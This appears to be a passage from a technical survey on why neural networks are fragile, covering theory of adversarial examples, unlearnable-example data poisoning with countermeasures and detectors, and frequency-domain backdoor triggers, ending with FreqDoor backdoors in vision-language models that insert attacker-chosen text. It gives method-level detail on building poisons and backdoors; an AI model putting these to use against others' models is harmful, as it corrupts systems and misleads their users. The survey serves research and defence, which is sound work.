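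The proof requires the number of input coordinates, d, to be very large compared with the number of clusters, k. Under its stated condition, 100 orthogonal clusters with noise of standard deviation 1 in each coordinate would need inputs with more than eight billion coordinates. If the standard deviation is only 1/√d, which makes the clusters very tight, about 44,000 coordinates would be enough. Only the proof requires inputs this large, and the effect appears in experiments with far fewer coordinates.

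### What an attacker can compute without the weights

The harmful direction in these theorems depends only on the data. When the two classes have equally many clusters, this direction, the signed sum of the cluster centres, points along the difference between the average positive example and the average negative one. An attacker with labelled examples from the same source can estimate this difference without seeing the target's weights, its training set or the division into clusters. The attacker otherwise needs to know only that the target is a network of the kind the theorem covers.

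The same shift, with its sign reversed for negative inputs, works on every such network, so it transfers between them. It resembles the universal perturbation that Shah and colleagues found.

There is much less evidence that an attacker can succeed without the network's weights on real images. Vardi and colleagues tested the direction computed from the data, but only on synthetic inputs. The image experiments described below measured robustness with attacks that require the weights.

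### Training time, overlapping features and depth

Both theorems describe the limit that a network approaches if training never stops, and the approach can be extremely slow. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, analysed two ReLU units trained on two points, −1 and +1. The most robust boundary is at 0, and in this case gradient descent converges to it, but the distance shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln(t), where t is the number of training steps. Going from a thousand steps to a million halves the distance, and halving it again requires continuing to a trillion. A theorem about the limit, whether it proves robustness or fragility, may therefore be a poor guide to a network trained for a realistic time.

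Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, closed this gap for the cluster data by analysing gradient descent over a finite number of steps. They proved that each unit's weights come close to a multiple of either the sum of the positive centres or the sum of the negative centres, which they call feature averaging. The shift that flips the linear score in the worked example also flips the resulting network's output, so the 7% figure holds approximately for the network too.

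The proof assumes exactly orthogonal cluster centres, very small starting weights, a small learning rate and a fixed output layer. It also requires the input dimension d to be at least of order k¹⁰, where k is the number of clusters. For ten clusters, that is ten billion dimensions, ignoring constant factors. In the paper's simulation, averaging appeared after 100 training steps with ten clusters in 3,072 dimensions.

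Real features are seldom orthogonal. In *Learning Gaussian Multi-Index Models with Gradient Flow*, Simsek and colleagues (2025) studied a related problem in which a network must recover k directions that all overlap by the same amount, β. Training can always come to rest at a solution that averages the directions. They proved that this solution is a saddle point, which training can still escape, when β is below c/(c + k) for some constant c, and a minimum, where training can get stuck, when β is above that threshold. The threshold falls as k grows, so in this problem averaging is harder to avoid when there are many overlapping features.

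Adding layers did not make networks robust in the one comparison that varied depth. In *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs*, Min and Vidal (2025) trained models on 20 clusters in 2,000 dimensions. A two-layer ReLU network, a four-layer ReLU network, a network with the smooth tanh activation and a linear classifier all failed to become robust.

### Changing the labels or the activation function

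Averaging is possible because the labels don't require the network to tell clusters of the same class apart. Li and colleagues proved that if the training labels identify each example's cluster, gradient descent gives each cluster its own units. Adding up the cluster probabilities for each class yields a two-class classifier that withstands shifts of order √d, the best possible order. The finer labels alone do not guarantee robustness, since Li and colleagues also constructed a fragile network that fits them almost perfectly, but gradient descent trained on these labels is biased towards the robust solution.

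Experiments with ResNet-18 tested the idea on real images. One network learned to tell odd digits from even ones. Another learned to recognize all ten digits, and its outputs were then combined into odd and even. The same comparison was run on CIFAR-10, with the ten classes split into two groups of five. On both data sets, the network trained with ten labels kept more of its accuracy under attack.

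Another remedy leaves the labels alone and changes the activation function, the rule that turns a unit's input into its output. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, replaced ReLU with

max(0, w·x)^p / ‖w‖^(p−1)

which they call polynomial ReLU. With p = 1 it is ordinary ReLU. For inputs of length 1, a higher p multiplies the ReLU output by the cosine of the angle between w and x, raised to the power p − 1. Suppose there are 50 positive clusters. A unit that points at their average has a cosine of 1/√50 with each centre, so p = 3 cuts its response to a fiftieth. A unit that points straight at one centre loses nothing. Training therefore pulls units towards individual centres.

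The new activation also weakens the attack. With centres rescaled to length 1, one unit for each cluster and p = 3, the shift from the worked example lowers the correct unit's output from 1 to 0.97. Each of the 50 units of the opposite class outputs 0.01³ in response to a 1% trace, for a total of 0.00005.

In 2024 Min and Vidal proved only that units move in the right directions early in training, and conjectured the rest. Their 2025 paper proved the conjecture for p > 2, using a squared-error loss and tight clusters. The trained network comes close to withstanding shifts of half the distance between clusters, which they showed is the most any classifier can withstand. The proof requires starting weights that clearly favour one centre over the others. Random weights don't meet this condition, but they also worked in the experiments.

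On real data, the benefit is clear but the mechanism is less clear. When Min and Vidal trained networks to separate odd from even digits, robustness rose with p, and accuracy on clean images was slightly higher than with ReLU. The theory suggests that the units would learn individual digits, but they did not. Robustness also improved when Min and Vidal trained a small classifier on features that a pretrained network extracted from photographs. Such features tend to form clusters. Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026) use this structure to obtain robustness guarantees in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*.

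### Fragile features in the data

A rival account attributes the vulnerability to the data. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that ordinary data sets contain many non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the label but that tiny changes can reverse and people cannot make sense of. In their account, training for accuracy favors these features because they improve predictions, and an adversarial example works by inserting such features from another class.

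In their best-known experiment, Ilyas and colleagues altered images until a network assigned them to a wrong class, labelled the images with that wrong class and trained a new network on them. The labels look wrong to a person, but the new network did well on ordinary, correctly labelled images, so the alterations must have carried real information about the classes. The researchers also removed the non-robust features from a data set, and ordinary training on the resulting data produced a fairly robust network.

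The experiment with wrong labels does not distinguish between the two accounts, because it can succeed whether or not the data forced the network to be fragile. In the cluster example, the signed sum of the centres classifies clean inputs correctly but breaks under a small shift, so it is a non-robust feature. *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations* explains how a network with one hidden layer can learn from such mislabelled examples when the training inputs are orthogonal. Vardi and colleagues showed that under these conditions a robust network exists but training does not find it. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations*, later proved a similar result about learning from mislabelled examples for any data distribution.

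The accounts differ on what should happen when the learner changes but the data don't. If the bias of training is the cause, a learner with a different bias can be robust without losing accuracy, and the averaged direction should no longer fool it. If fragile features hold information that robust ones lack, any learner that ignores them will lose accuracy. Developers would then have to change the data or accept a less accurate model.

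Min and Vidal's odd-and-even experiment is close to a direct test and favours the bias account, though only on an easy task. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) also argues that the learner matters, because non-robust features are useful in supervised training but not in other kinds of training. By contrast, *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports such features throughout medical image data. Non-robust features can also mislead standard networks without an attacker, and *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unaltered test images where this happens and robust networks do better.

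The two accounts may partly describe the same thing. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features are small pieces of meaningful ones, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. Li and colleagues conjecture that real networks merge many meaningful, robust features into one fragile feature. If both are right, training produces fragile features by badly combining meaningful parts already present in the data.

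Another possible cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions have to overlap. ResNet-18, for example, distinguishes 1,000 classes using 512 internal dimensions. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) describes how an attacker can activate features in combinations that natural data never produce, much like the 1% traces in the worked example. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) concludes from experiments on small models and ResNet-18 that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples. They can also arise without it, since the cluster proofs assume more dimensions than clusters.

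Some adversarial examples may not use features of the data at all. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", blind spots specific to one set of weights. An attacker could not locate them just from knowing the data and the general bias of training.

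## Image experiments with planted shortcuts

The easy feature was visible in Shah and colleagues' images of digits stacked on photographs. An attacker can hide an equally easy feature in ordinary photographs by making very slight pixel changes that depend on the class. A network trained on the altered photographs learns the hidden pattern and little else, so it fails on clean photographs, which lack the pattern. This is an availability attack, and researchers often call the altered images unlearnable examples.

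Most of this research presents the attack as a way to protect data. One company, for example, collected more than three billion face images without consent to build commercial face recognition models. If people add a hidden pattern to their photographs before posting them, a company that trains on them may get a useless model. The owner of the images is then technically the attacker, although some papers call the owner the defender and the company the attacker.

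Owners want their photographs to look normal, so most methods change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. The standard test uses CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs in ten classes, so random guessing gets 10% right.

### Three ways to make the perturbations

Let δᵢ be the change, or perturbation, that the attacker adds to image xᵢ with label yᵢ. The attacker wants to

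maximize L_clean(θ*), where θ* minimizes Σ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ + δᵢ), yᵢ)

Here θ* is the weights that a network f learns from the perturbed images, ℓ is the loss on one image, and L_clean is the average loss on clean images. One group of methods pursues this goal directly, using approximations to avoid a full training run for every candidate. DeepConfuse, a 2019 attack, alternates between training a surrogate model for a few steps and improving a second network that produces the perturbations. Yuan and Wu's kernel attack is also in this group.

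Error-minimizing noise, which Huang and colleagues introduced in 2021, makes images as easy as possible for a surrogate model to classify. Once the training loss is close to zero, there is almost no error left to correct, so the network doesn't have to learn what the photographs show.

The third method uses adversarial examples as training data. The attacker trains an ordinary network on clean images, then perturbs each image until that network misclassifies it, but keeps the correct label. For instance, a picture of a ship might carry faint features of a frog but still be labeled "ship". A new network trained on such pictures learns to associate frog features with ships.

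### Linear separability and the test of cause

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) asked in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* why methods with such different goals all succeed. ResNet-18 scored 94.7% after training on clean CIFAR-10, but 28.8% after training on images perturbed by DeepConfuse, 19.9% with error-minimizing noise and 6.3% with adversarial examples. The last figure is lower than random guessing would give, probably because the network had learned to consistently mistake one class for another.

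Yu and colleagues then examined the perturbations without the photographs. For each of five attacks, counting two versions of the adversarial examples separately, they gave each perturbation the label of its image and fitted a linear model. The model classified 100% of the perturbations correctly for four attacks and 91.5% for the fifth, compared with 49.9% for the clean photographs. The perturbations were therefore linearly separable, or nearly so, meaning that straight cuts can separate the classes, and this makes them the simplest kind of feature by Shah and colleagues' measure.

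This result doesn't show that separability causes the damage. Optimized perturbations have many properties, and separability could be a by-product of whatever misleads the network. To test for cause, Yu and colleagues needed separable noise that had not been optimized.

The researchers made synthetic noise without using a network or photographs. They picked a random corner of a high-dimensional cube for each class, scattered points around it, turned each coordinate of a point into a uniform patch of 8 × 8 pixels, and scaled the result down. ResNet-18 scored 13.5% after training on images with this noise, which did more damage than every optimized attack except the adversarial examples. On 100 classes of ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, the noise reduced the accuracy of four architectures from 79–83% to 11–15%.

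The synthetic noise took less than three seconds to make. Error-minimizing noise and adversarial examples each took about an hour on CIFAR-10. According to the paper's abstract, earlier attacks took dozens of hours on ImageNet, but the times measured on the 100 classes were roughly eight hours or more.

Separable noise works as a shortcut only if it remains easy to learn after the trainer's usual processing. When Yu and colleagues left out the patches and gave every pixel its own value, the noise was just as separable, but networks trained on it stayed accurate. Trainers routinely crop and flip images at random, which destroys a pattern of unrelated pixels.

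The synthetic noise does not depend on the photographs, so an owner can prepare it before seeing them. In *Transferable Unlearnable Examples*, Ren, Xu and colleagues (2022) took perturbations from CIFAR-10 and added them to a collection of house-number photographs. Networks trained on the altered photographs scored 9.6% with synthetic noise and 27.6% with error-minimizing noise. Error-minimizing noise made for the house numbers had reduced accuracy to 11.6%, so its effect depends partly on the images it was made for.

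### A single pixel

The shortcut can be a single pixel rather than a pattern covering the whole image. In *One-Pixel Shortcut*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) chose one pixel position and one colour for each class, then set that pixel to that colour in every training image of the class. They considered 8,192 candidates per class (eight extreme colours at each of 1,024 positions) and picked the one that changed the class's images by a large and consistent amount. The search took about 30 seconds and did not use a neural network.

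| Network | Trained on clean images | Trained with one pixel changed |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 70.3% | 22.2% |
| ResNet-18 | 94.0% | 15.6% |
| DenseNet-121 | 94.1% | 11.5% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 96.1% | 12.8% |
| CVT-7-4 (vision transformer) | 87.5% | 18.2% |
| CCT-7-3×1 (vision transformer) | 89.0% | 18.0% |

The vision transformers used a variant of Adam and the other networks used SGD, so neither optimizer prevented the attack. Size made no clear difference. Networks of the same design, ranging from 0.4 million to 146 million parameters, all scored between 15% and 22%.

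A ResNet-18 trained on clean images classified 99.5% of the one-pixel images correctly. The rule it had learned therefore fitted the altered data almost perfectly, but training on that data produced a different rule. When Wu and colleagues shuffled the planted pixels among the images, the network trained on one-pixel images gave the answer that matched the pixel 72% of the time, whatever the photograph showed.

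The choice of pixel mattered, because a pixel is a strong shortcut only if the network can find it easily. With a random position and colour for each class, accuracy averaged 50.7% over ten runs and varied widely. It was 46.2% with the chosen position but random colours, and 85.3% with a fixed colour at varying positions.

### A shortcut that a linear model can't read

*What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* (Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues, 2023) repeated the linear test on newer attacks and found one exception, autoregressive perturbations, in which a class-specific rule generates each pixel's value from those of its neighbours. A linear model fitted only 39.58% of these perturbations, compared with 53.88% of clean photographs. The attack still worked, since ResNet-18 scored 13.8% after training on the perturbed images.

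A linear model assigns a fixed weight to each pixel position, so it can recognize a class only if certain positions tend to be bright or dark. An autoregressive pattern encodes the class in the relation between neighbouring pixels, wherever they are in the image. Convolutional filters respond to such relations, and a convolutional network with only two layers can separate the patterns. Kim and Sandoval-Segura (2024), in *Learning From Convolution-based Unlearnable Datasets*, tested how much a network depends on these patterns by adding them to test images it had never seen. Its accuracy was 100% when the pattern matched the image's class and 0% when it came from a different class.

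Linear separability is therefore not necessary for a successful attack. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues suggest "simple perturbations" as a better description, and the evidence supports adding "for this kind of network". With that addition, the description accounts for the success of the autoregressive patterns, which are easy for a convolutional model but hard for a linear one. It also accounts for the failure of Yu and colleagues' unpatched noise against a network that trains on cropped and flipped images, even though a linear model learns that noise easily.

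Sandoval-Segura and colleagues also tested whether the networks learn only the shortcut. They froze networks trained on perturbed data and retrained only the last layer, using 5,000 clean images. Accuracy rose to 70.0% for adversarial examples and 58.7% for autoregressive perturbations, but reached only 39.6% for error-minimizing noise. A network with random weights reached 36.0%. Some networks had therefore learned useful features but given them little weight.

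This should worry an owner who wants no information to leak, but it gives the trainer little practical advantage. Yu and colleagues reached 82.6% accuracy by training a network from scratch on a clean tenth of CIFAR-10, which is also 5,000 images.

### Perturbation-induced linearization

Even though linear separability is not necessary, attackers can still exploit it cheaply. Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, optimized perturbations using only a linear classifier as the surrogate. They first trained the classifier on clean images and then froze it. For each image x, they looked for a perturbation δ with two properties:

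- When the classifier sees δ alone, it gives the image's correct label.
- When it sees x − δ, it considers all classes about equally likely.

The first property creates the shortcut, and the second hides whatever a linear model could have learned from the photograph. The owner publishes x − δ, so the trained network learns the relation between δ and the label with its sign reversed. The first property causes nearly all of the drop in accuracy. Accuracy stayed at 90.7% without it, but still fell to 13.1% without the second.

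Making the perturbations for CIFAR-10 took 40.5 seconds, compared with 27 minutes for error-minimizing noise and 15 hours for a version of that noise built to resist adversarial training. Yu and colleagues' synthetic noise took 2.5 seconds, but it was less robust when the trainer removed or shuffled the colours.

On CIFAR-10, the perturbations reduced accuracy from 92.1% to 12.8% for ResNet-18, from 89.5% to 20.3% for ResNet-50, from 90.6% to 15.2% for VGG-19, from 93.5% to 17.7% for DenseNet-121 and from 91.9% to 14.1% for MobileNet-V2. On 100 ImageNet classes, all five networks scored between 1.4% and 3.1%. The surrogate had no convolutional layers and all five targets did, so the attack transferred without knowledge of the target's architecture. Liu and colleagues did not include a vision transformer in this comparison.

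They propose that unlearnable examples in general work by making networks behave more like linear models. As evidence, they report that networks trained on partly perturbed data were more easily fooled by a one-step adversarial attack, which works best on nearly linear functions. This held for all eight methods they tested.

This evidence is indirect, because a network can become fragile for other reasons. At the smallest attack strength, autoregressive perturbations caused an extra loss of 25 percentage points, and Liu and colleagues' perturbations caused 16. Liu and colleagues' method scored lower even though it was designed to produce linear behaviour and a linear model can't fit the autoregressive patterns, which suggests that the measure doesn't track linearity closely.

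### Perturbing only part of the data

In the experiments so far, the attacker perturbed every training image. An attacker who controls only some of them achieves much less, as with the kernel attack. When Yu and colleagues perturbed 80% of CIFAR-10 with synthetic noise, ResNet-18 still scored 86.3%, compared with 86.5% when trained on the clean 20% alone. The perturbed images did not improve the network's accuracy, but they did not stop it from learning from the clean ones.

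Liu and colleagues explain this with gradients, the directions in which training moves the weights. If the gradients from clean and perturbed images are at right angles, one small training step changes the loss on clean images by

−η(1 − α)‖g‖²

where η is the learning rate, α the perturbed share and g the gradient from the clean images. The network then learns from the clean images as it would without the others, only more slowly.

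The assumption that the two gradients are at right angles holds only after the first few passes through the data. For autoregressive perturbations, the gradients pointed in almost the same direction for the first four passes, so the network was learning much the same things from perturbed images as it would from clean ones. This fits Sandoval-Segura and colleagues' finding that networks trained on those perturbations had useful features early in training but later lost them.

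An availability attack of this kind is therefore a poor way to sabotage a model whose trainer has other data, but it can still keep the model from recognizing a single class. When Yu and colleagues perturbed all the images of one CIFAR-10 class, accuracy was 2.7% on that class and 94.7% on the rest. In a face recognition test with 10,575 people, they perturbed the photographs of 50. The network recognized those 50 people 13.6% of the time and the others more than 80%. That may be enough for someone who only wants to avoid recognition.

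### Compression, colour removal and adversarial training

A trainer who suspects perturbations can convert the images to grayscale or compress them as JPEG files before using them, which are the simplest methods. JPEG compression discards fine detail that people hardly notice, and an invisible perturbation is likely to be in that detail. Adversarial training takes more computation. In this method, the trainer sets a limit, called the budget, on the changes to each image.

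Liu and colleagues compared these countermeasures on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18. The figures are percent accuracy on clean test images, and lower JPEG quality means stronger compression.

| Training images | No countermeasure | Grayscale | JPEG, quality 50 | JPEG, quality 10 | Adversarial training, budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 91 | 89 | 88 | 84 | 81 |
| Error-minimizing noise | 25 | 89 | 55 | 81 | 80 |
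| Targeted adversarial examples | 19 | 19 | 79 | 83 | 78 |
| Kernel attack | 30 | 71 | 63 | 75 | 78 |
| Synthetic separable noise | 24 | 83 | 35 | 79 | 80 |
| Autoregressive perturbations | 18 | 38 | 87 | 83 | 72 |
| Perturbation-induced linearization | 13 | 17 | 51 | 77 | 79 |

Converting the images to grayscale completely undid the error-minimizing noise, which suggests the shortcut lay mostly in the colours. It did nothing against the targeted adversarial examples, but compression removed those. Synthetic noise survived moderate compression best, probably because its uniform patches contain little fine detail. Every attack in the table lost most of its effect under the strongest compression and under adversarial training.

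Adversarial training needs a large enough perturbation budget to work. Zhu, Yu and Gao (2023), in *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples*, used error-minimizing noise with a limit of 8/255 and varied the trainer's budget. Accuracy stayed at 10% with a budget of 2/255, then rose to 19% at 3/255 and 70% at 4/255. It peaked at 77% and fell to 62% at 16/255, because very large budgets also destroy useful detail.

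Zhu and colleagues also proved that if the attacker's limit is four times the trainer's budget, some set of perturbations stays linearly separable despite any change adversarial training can make. The proof requires much larger images than those in CIFAR-10, but adversarial training failed at the same ratio in the experiment.

The one-pixel attack can turn a dark pixel white, which is a much larger change than 8/255. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training with a limit of 8/255 per pixel left ResNet-18 at 11.1% accuracy. Methods that disturb small areas worked better. Blanking out random squares raised accuracy to 61.7%, and adding a set of random image distortions raised it to 79.7%.

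Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found a remedy that needs less computation for perturbations that are the same for every image of a class. They fitted a linear model to the perturbed images, then removed the directions it relied on from each image. A network trained on the resulting images reached 87.9% accuracy when the perturbation was a single pixel and 90.4% when it was random noise fixed for each class. The method had no effect on autoregressive perturbations, as one would expect if a linear model can't find them.

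### Detection with simple networks

The perturbations are effective because simple models can fit them easily, and this also makes them detectable. A linear model fits clean CIFAR-10 photographs poorly, so if it fits a new data set almost perfectly, someone has probably planted a shortcut. Zhu and colleagues turned this into a test that needs no clean copy of the images. Linear models fitted 46.5% of clean CIFAR-10 and between 78% and 100% of six perturbed versions. Two-layer networks separated clean from perturbed data more clearly, fitting 57% of the clean data and at least 97% of each perturbed version.

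Zhu and colleagues also proved that if images have enough pixels, adding random noise fixed for each class makes the perturbed images linearly separable, not only the noise. For a data set with as many images and classes as CIFAR-10 and a noise limit of 8/255, the guarantee becomes meaningful at about 250,000 colour values per image (290 by 290 pixels). CIFAR-10 images have only 3,072 values, but a linear classifier built directly from the noise patterns still classified 49,963 of the 50,000 correctly, so the proof requires far more pixels than were needed in practice.

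A second test adds a large constant to every pixel in training, which ruins the photographs but leaves the planted pattern readable. With a detection threshold of 70%, it still flagged data sets in which 60% of the images carried perturbations, but it missed most data sets in which 20% did.

The test with simple networks fails under strong random cropping, colour changes and grayscale conversion, because the two-layer network can no longer fit the shortcut. These distortions also weaken the attack. When the training images contained error-minimizing noise, training with the distortions raised accuracy from 10% to 76%. Zhu and colleagues raised it to 88% by also adding adversarial noise computed on a two-layer network.

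### What still works

An owner can't change the copies of a published image that others have saved, whereas a trainer can try every countermeasure, including ones that researchers invent later. The fair measure of an attack is therefore its effect under the best countermeasure. Zhu and colleagues compared several countermeasures on eight attacks, and for each attack at least one brought accuracy to 84% or more. So many owners can expect to lower the trainer's accuracy by around ten percentage points and make the trainer use some extra computation.

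A few attacks have done better:

- Wu and colleagues combined the one-pixel shortcut with error-minimizing noise, so that a countermeasure against one leaves the other in place. Accuracy was 10.6% under adversarial training, and the best of their eight countermeasures reached only 46.2%. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues' linear method reached 39.4%.
- Another attack blurs each class with its own filter. Kim and Sandoval-Segura largely undid it on CIFAR-10 by sharpening the images at random and removing high image frequencies, which raised accuracy from 23.3% to 78.5%. On 100 ImageNet classes they reached only 43.1%, compared with 81.8% for clean data. The blur is visible, however, and when Liu and colleagues limited the changes to 8/255, the attack barely worked.
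- *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) reports 74.5% accuracy under adversarial training, which is 21.5% lower than training on the original images. Part of that gap is the cost of adversarial training itself, which reduced accuracy by about seven points on clean CIFAR-10 in Sandoval-Segura and colleagues' experiments.

Most of these experiments are limited because the trainer starts from random weights and uses the labels throughout. Ren and colleagues let the trainer first learn features without labels, by teaching a network to recognize when two altered images come from the same original. Error-minimizing noise then reduced accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, whereas in ordinary training it reduced accuracy from 93.8% to 14.7%. A pattern that predicts the label doesn't help a network with a task that has no labels.

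Trainers also often start from a network already trained on other images. *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (2026) points out that earlier studies mostly ignored this case, and *When Priors Backfire* (2026) found that existing unlearnable examples lose their effect on such networks. The one-pixel shortcut may be an exception. Wu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on clean CIFAR-10, then continued its training on one-pixel images, and report that it still came to rely on the pixel. *When Priors Backfire* also introduces BAIT, a method of making unlearnable examples designed for pretrained networks.

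## Image experiments with triggers at chosen frequencies

A planted pattern works only if the network can detect it and the trainer's processing leaves it intact, and both depend partly on how fine the pattern is. JPEG compression, for instance, undid several availability attacks because it discards fine detail. Some attackers therefore choose how fine to make a backdoor trigger, by splitting an image into coarse and fine patterns, called spatial frequencies, and changing only some of them. The experiments give little evidence that spectral bias explains why these attacks succeed, although it also concerns frequencies.

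### Splitting an image into frequencies

Take a grey image of four pixels, with brightness 100 and 104 in the top row and 96 and 100 in the bottom row. It is the sum of four patterns:

- a flat pattern of 100 everywhere
- a left-right pattern, with −2 on the left and +2 on the right
- a top-bottom pattern, with +2 at the top and −2 at the bottom
- a checkerboard, which has strength 0 in this image

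The flat pattern has the lowest frequency and the checkerboard the highest. To place a trigger in the highest band, an attacker sets the strength of the checkerboard to 3 and adds the patterns up again. The pixels become 103 and 101 in the top row and 93 and 103 in the bottom row. For a trigger in the lowest band, the attacker raises the strength of the flat pattern by 3, which makes every pixel slightly brighter. Both triggers change each pixel by the same amount.

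Larger images work the same way. The discrete cosine transform, which JPEG compression also uses, splits a 32 × 32 pixel image into 1,024 patterns, numbered from (0, 0) to (31, 31). The two numbers are how many times the pattern switches between light and dark going down and across the image.

### The traces that ordinary triggers leave

Brightness mostly changes gradually across natural images, so their fine patterns (high frequencies) are weaker than their coarse ones (low frequencies). *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers* (Zeng, Park and colleagues, 2021) examined eight triggers from earlier attacks, including a white square, a watermark and a faint overlay of a cartoon cat. All eight left unusually strong high frequencies in the images. A pasted square has sharp edges, and an overlay combines two unrelated pictures, so neighbouring pixels differ more than usual. Image generators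 leave similar traces when they enlarge a small internal picture to full size.

These traces make triggered images fairly easy to detect. Zeng and colleagues trained a detector on the frequencies of clean images and of images they had altered with random blocks, noise, shadows and overlays. The training data included no real triggers, yet the detector caught 98.5% of triggered images on average across three data sets. On CIFAR-10, a detector that used raw pixels caught between 0% and 72%, depending on the trigger.

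False alarms were a bigger problem. The reported accuracies imply that the frequency detector wrongly flagged about 2% of clean CIFAR-10 images and 12% of clean traffic signs. When Zeng and colleagues applied the CIFAR-10 detector to traffic signs, it flagged more than 60% of the clean ones. Further training on 100 clean signs and 100 altered copies reduced this to about 17%, but the detector then caught only 46% of the overlays.

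Zeng and colleagues next designed a trigger without high frequencies. They started from a blank pattern and repeatedly adjusted it to push a cleanly trained network towards one class, filtering out fine detail at each step. With a poison fraction of 10%, this smooth trigger succeeded 97.25% of the time and reduced clean accuracy by only one percentage point. Ordinary patches and pictures put through the same kind of filter succeeded 75.5% of the time on average, and the network took longer to learn them.

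Both kinds of trigger lacked fine detail, so low image frequency alone does not explain why the network learned the designed one so easily. The designed trigger also had the advantage of pointing in a direction that already influenced a trained network. Its attack success rate reached about 95% within one pass through the data, while the network's training accuracy was still below 30%.

Defenders can adapt too. After Zeng and colleagues trained their detector on the smooth trigger, it also caught 89% of images with other filtered triggers. Screening inputs with this detector cut the smooth trigger's success rate to about 20%.

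### Triggers in fixed bands

In *Backdoor Attack through Frequency Domain*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2021) put the trigger into chosen frequencies. Their attack, FTrojan, changes two frequencies in an image's colour channels, a middle one at (15, 15) and the highest at (31, 31). On small images they used a strength of 30. Under the usual scaling of the frequency transform, each of the two changes then shifts every value in those channels by at most about 2 levels out of 255. With 5% of the training images poisoned, the attack succeeded at least 99% of the time on five data sets, and accuracy on clean images fell by at most about one percentage point. The attacker needs access to some of the training data but not to the network.

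The researchers also trained new networks with the trigger at a single frequency, keeping its strength the same. These are some of the attack success rates:

| Frequency of the trigger | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 4) | 70.9% | 44.7% |
| (8, 8) | 13.7% | 77.1% |
| (12, 12) | 90.4% | 96.7% |
| (20, 20) | 99.7% | 95.2% |
| (28, 28) | 99.9% | 98.7% |

Low-frequency triggers did worst, whereas one would expect the opposite if networks learned coarse image patterns first. The exact order among the low frequencies may be partly chance, because the results at (8, 8) differ so much between the data sets, but higher frequencies did better in both.

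The four-pixel image suggests why. A network can detect the checkerboard by adding the two pixels on one diagonal and subtracting the other two, which gives 0 without the trigger and 12 with it. It can detect the brightness trigger by adding all four pixels, which gives 400 without the trigger and 412 with it. Natural images contain little checkerboard pattern, so a difference of 12 stands out, but their overall brightness varies so much that the same difference would usually go unnoticed. This agrees with Seddik and Seddik's Gaussian model, in which an attacker needs the least poison when the trigger lies in a direction where natural data hardly vary.

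Spreading the trigger across the image also defeated several defenses that look for a small patch. Neural Cleanse, which searches for a compact pattern that forces one answer, scored the backdoored networks below its alarm threshold. Februus cuts out the region that most influences the answer and fills it back in. With Februus applied on CIFAR-10, the attack still succeeded 77% of the time, and accuracy on clean images fell from 86% to 11%.

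### Triggers chosen with a sensitivity map

Hammoud and Ghanem (2021), in *Check Your Other Door! Creating Backdoor Attacks in the Frequency Domain*, criticized earlier attacks for choosing their frequencies arbitrarily. In their scenario, a customer hires the attacker to train a network, so the attacker knows its architecture and training data. The attacker first trains a clean network and maps its sensitivity to every frequency by adding one wave at a time to the test images and counting the errors each wave causes. The attacker then sets the frequencies to which the network is most sensitive to fixed values in some training images, relabels those images and trains the network that the customer will receive.

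For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the attack's success rate rose from 1.5% at a poison fraction of 0.1% to 72.3% at 0.2% and 99.4% at 1%. On ImageNet, it rose from 0.2% at a poison fraction of 0.5% to 87.7% at 1%. Clean accuracy hardly changed in any of these cases.

To test whether the map helped, Hammoud and Ghanem also poisoned 1% of ImageNet using randomly chosen frequencies. Two such triggers succeeded 53.9% and 56.9% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the trigger that used the sensitive frequencies. The comparison is reasonably fair because all three triggers changed the images by similar amounts. The map therefore helped the attacker, but an attacker who knew nothing about the network's sensitivity would still have succeeded more than half the time.

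The comparison with triggers at the least sensitive frequencies is harder to interpret. One such trigger succeeded 22.6% of the time, but it was fainter than the others. Another had about 40 times the squared pixel change of the sensitive trigger. It succeeded 0.3% of the time with 1% poison and 92.8% of the time with 2%. The network trained on that stronger trigger became very sensitive to frequencies that had hardly affected the clean network. A sensitivity map describes what a network has learned so far, and poisoning can change it.

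Moderate JPEG compression of the inputs, a simple defense, reduced this attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 to almost zero. But an attacker who expects compression can include compressed copies of the poisoned images in training. The success rate then stayed above 80%, even when the compression was strong enough to lower clean accuracy by ten percentage points.

### FreqDoor and vision-language models

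Vision-language models take an image and some text and produce text. *FreqDoor* (Prodhan, Hasan and Bhuiyan, 2026) planted frequency triggers in three of them: BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and LLaVA. A Fourier transform splits an image into waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). FreqDoor blends some of a second picture's amplitudes into the image and keeps the original phases, so the objects stay where they were. The backdoored model describes the image more or less normally but inserts text the attacker chose.

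This attacker has full access to the model. Prodhan and colleagues froze the image encoder and the language model and trained only the small component that connects them, with 40% of the training examples poisoned. On captions for Flickr8k photographs, the attack succeeded 98.4% to 99.8% of the time. On COCO, a more varied collection, it succeeded 89.3% of the time for BLIP-2, 83.6% for InstructBLIP and 54.5% for LLaVA.

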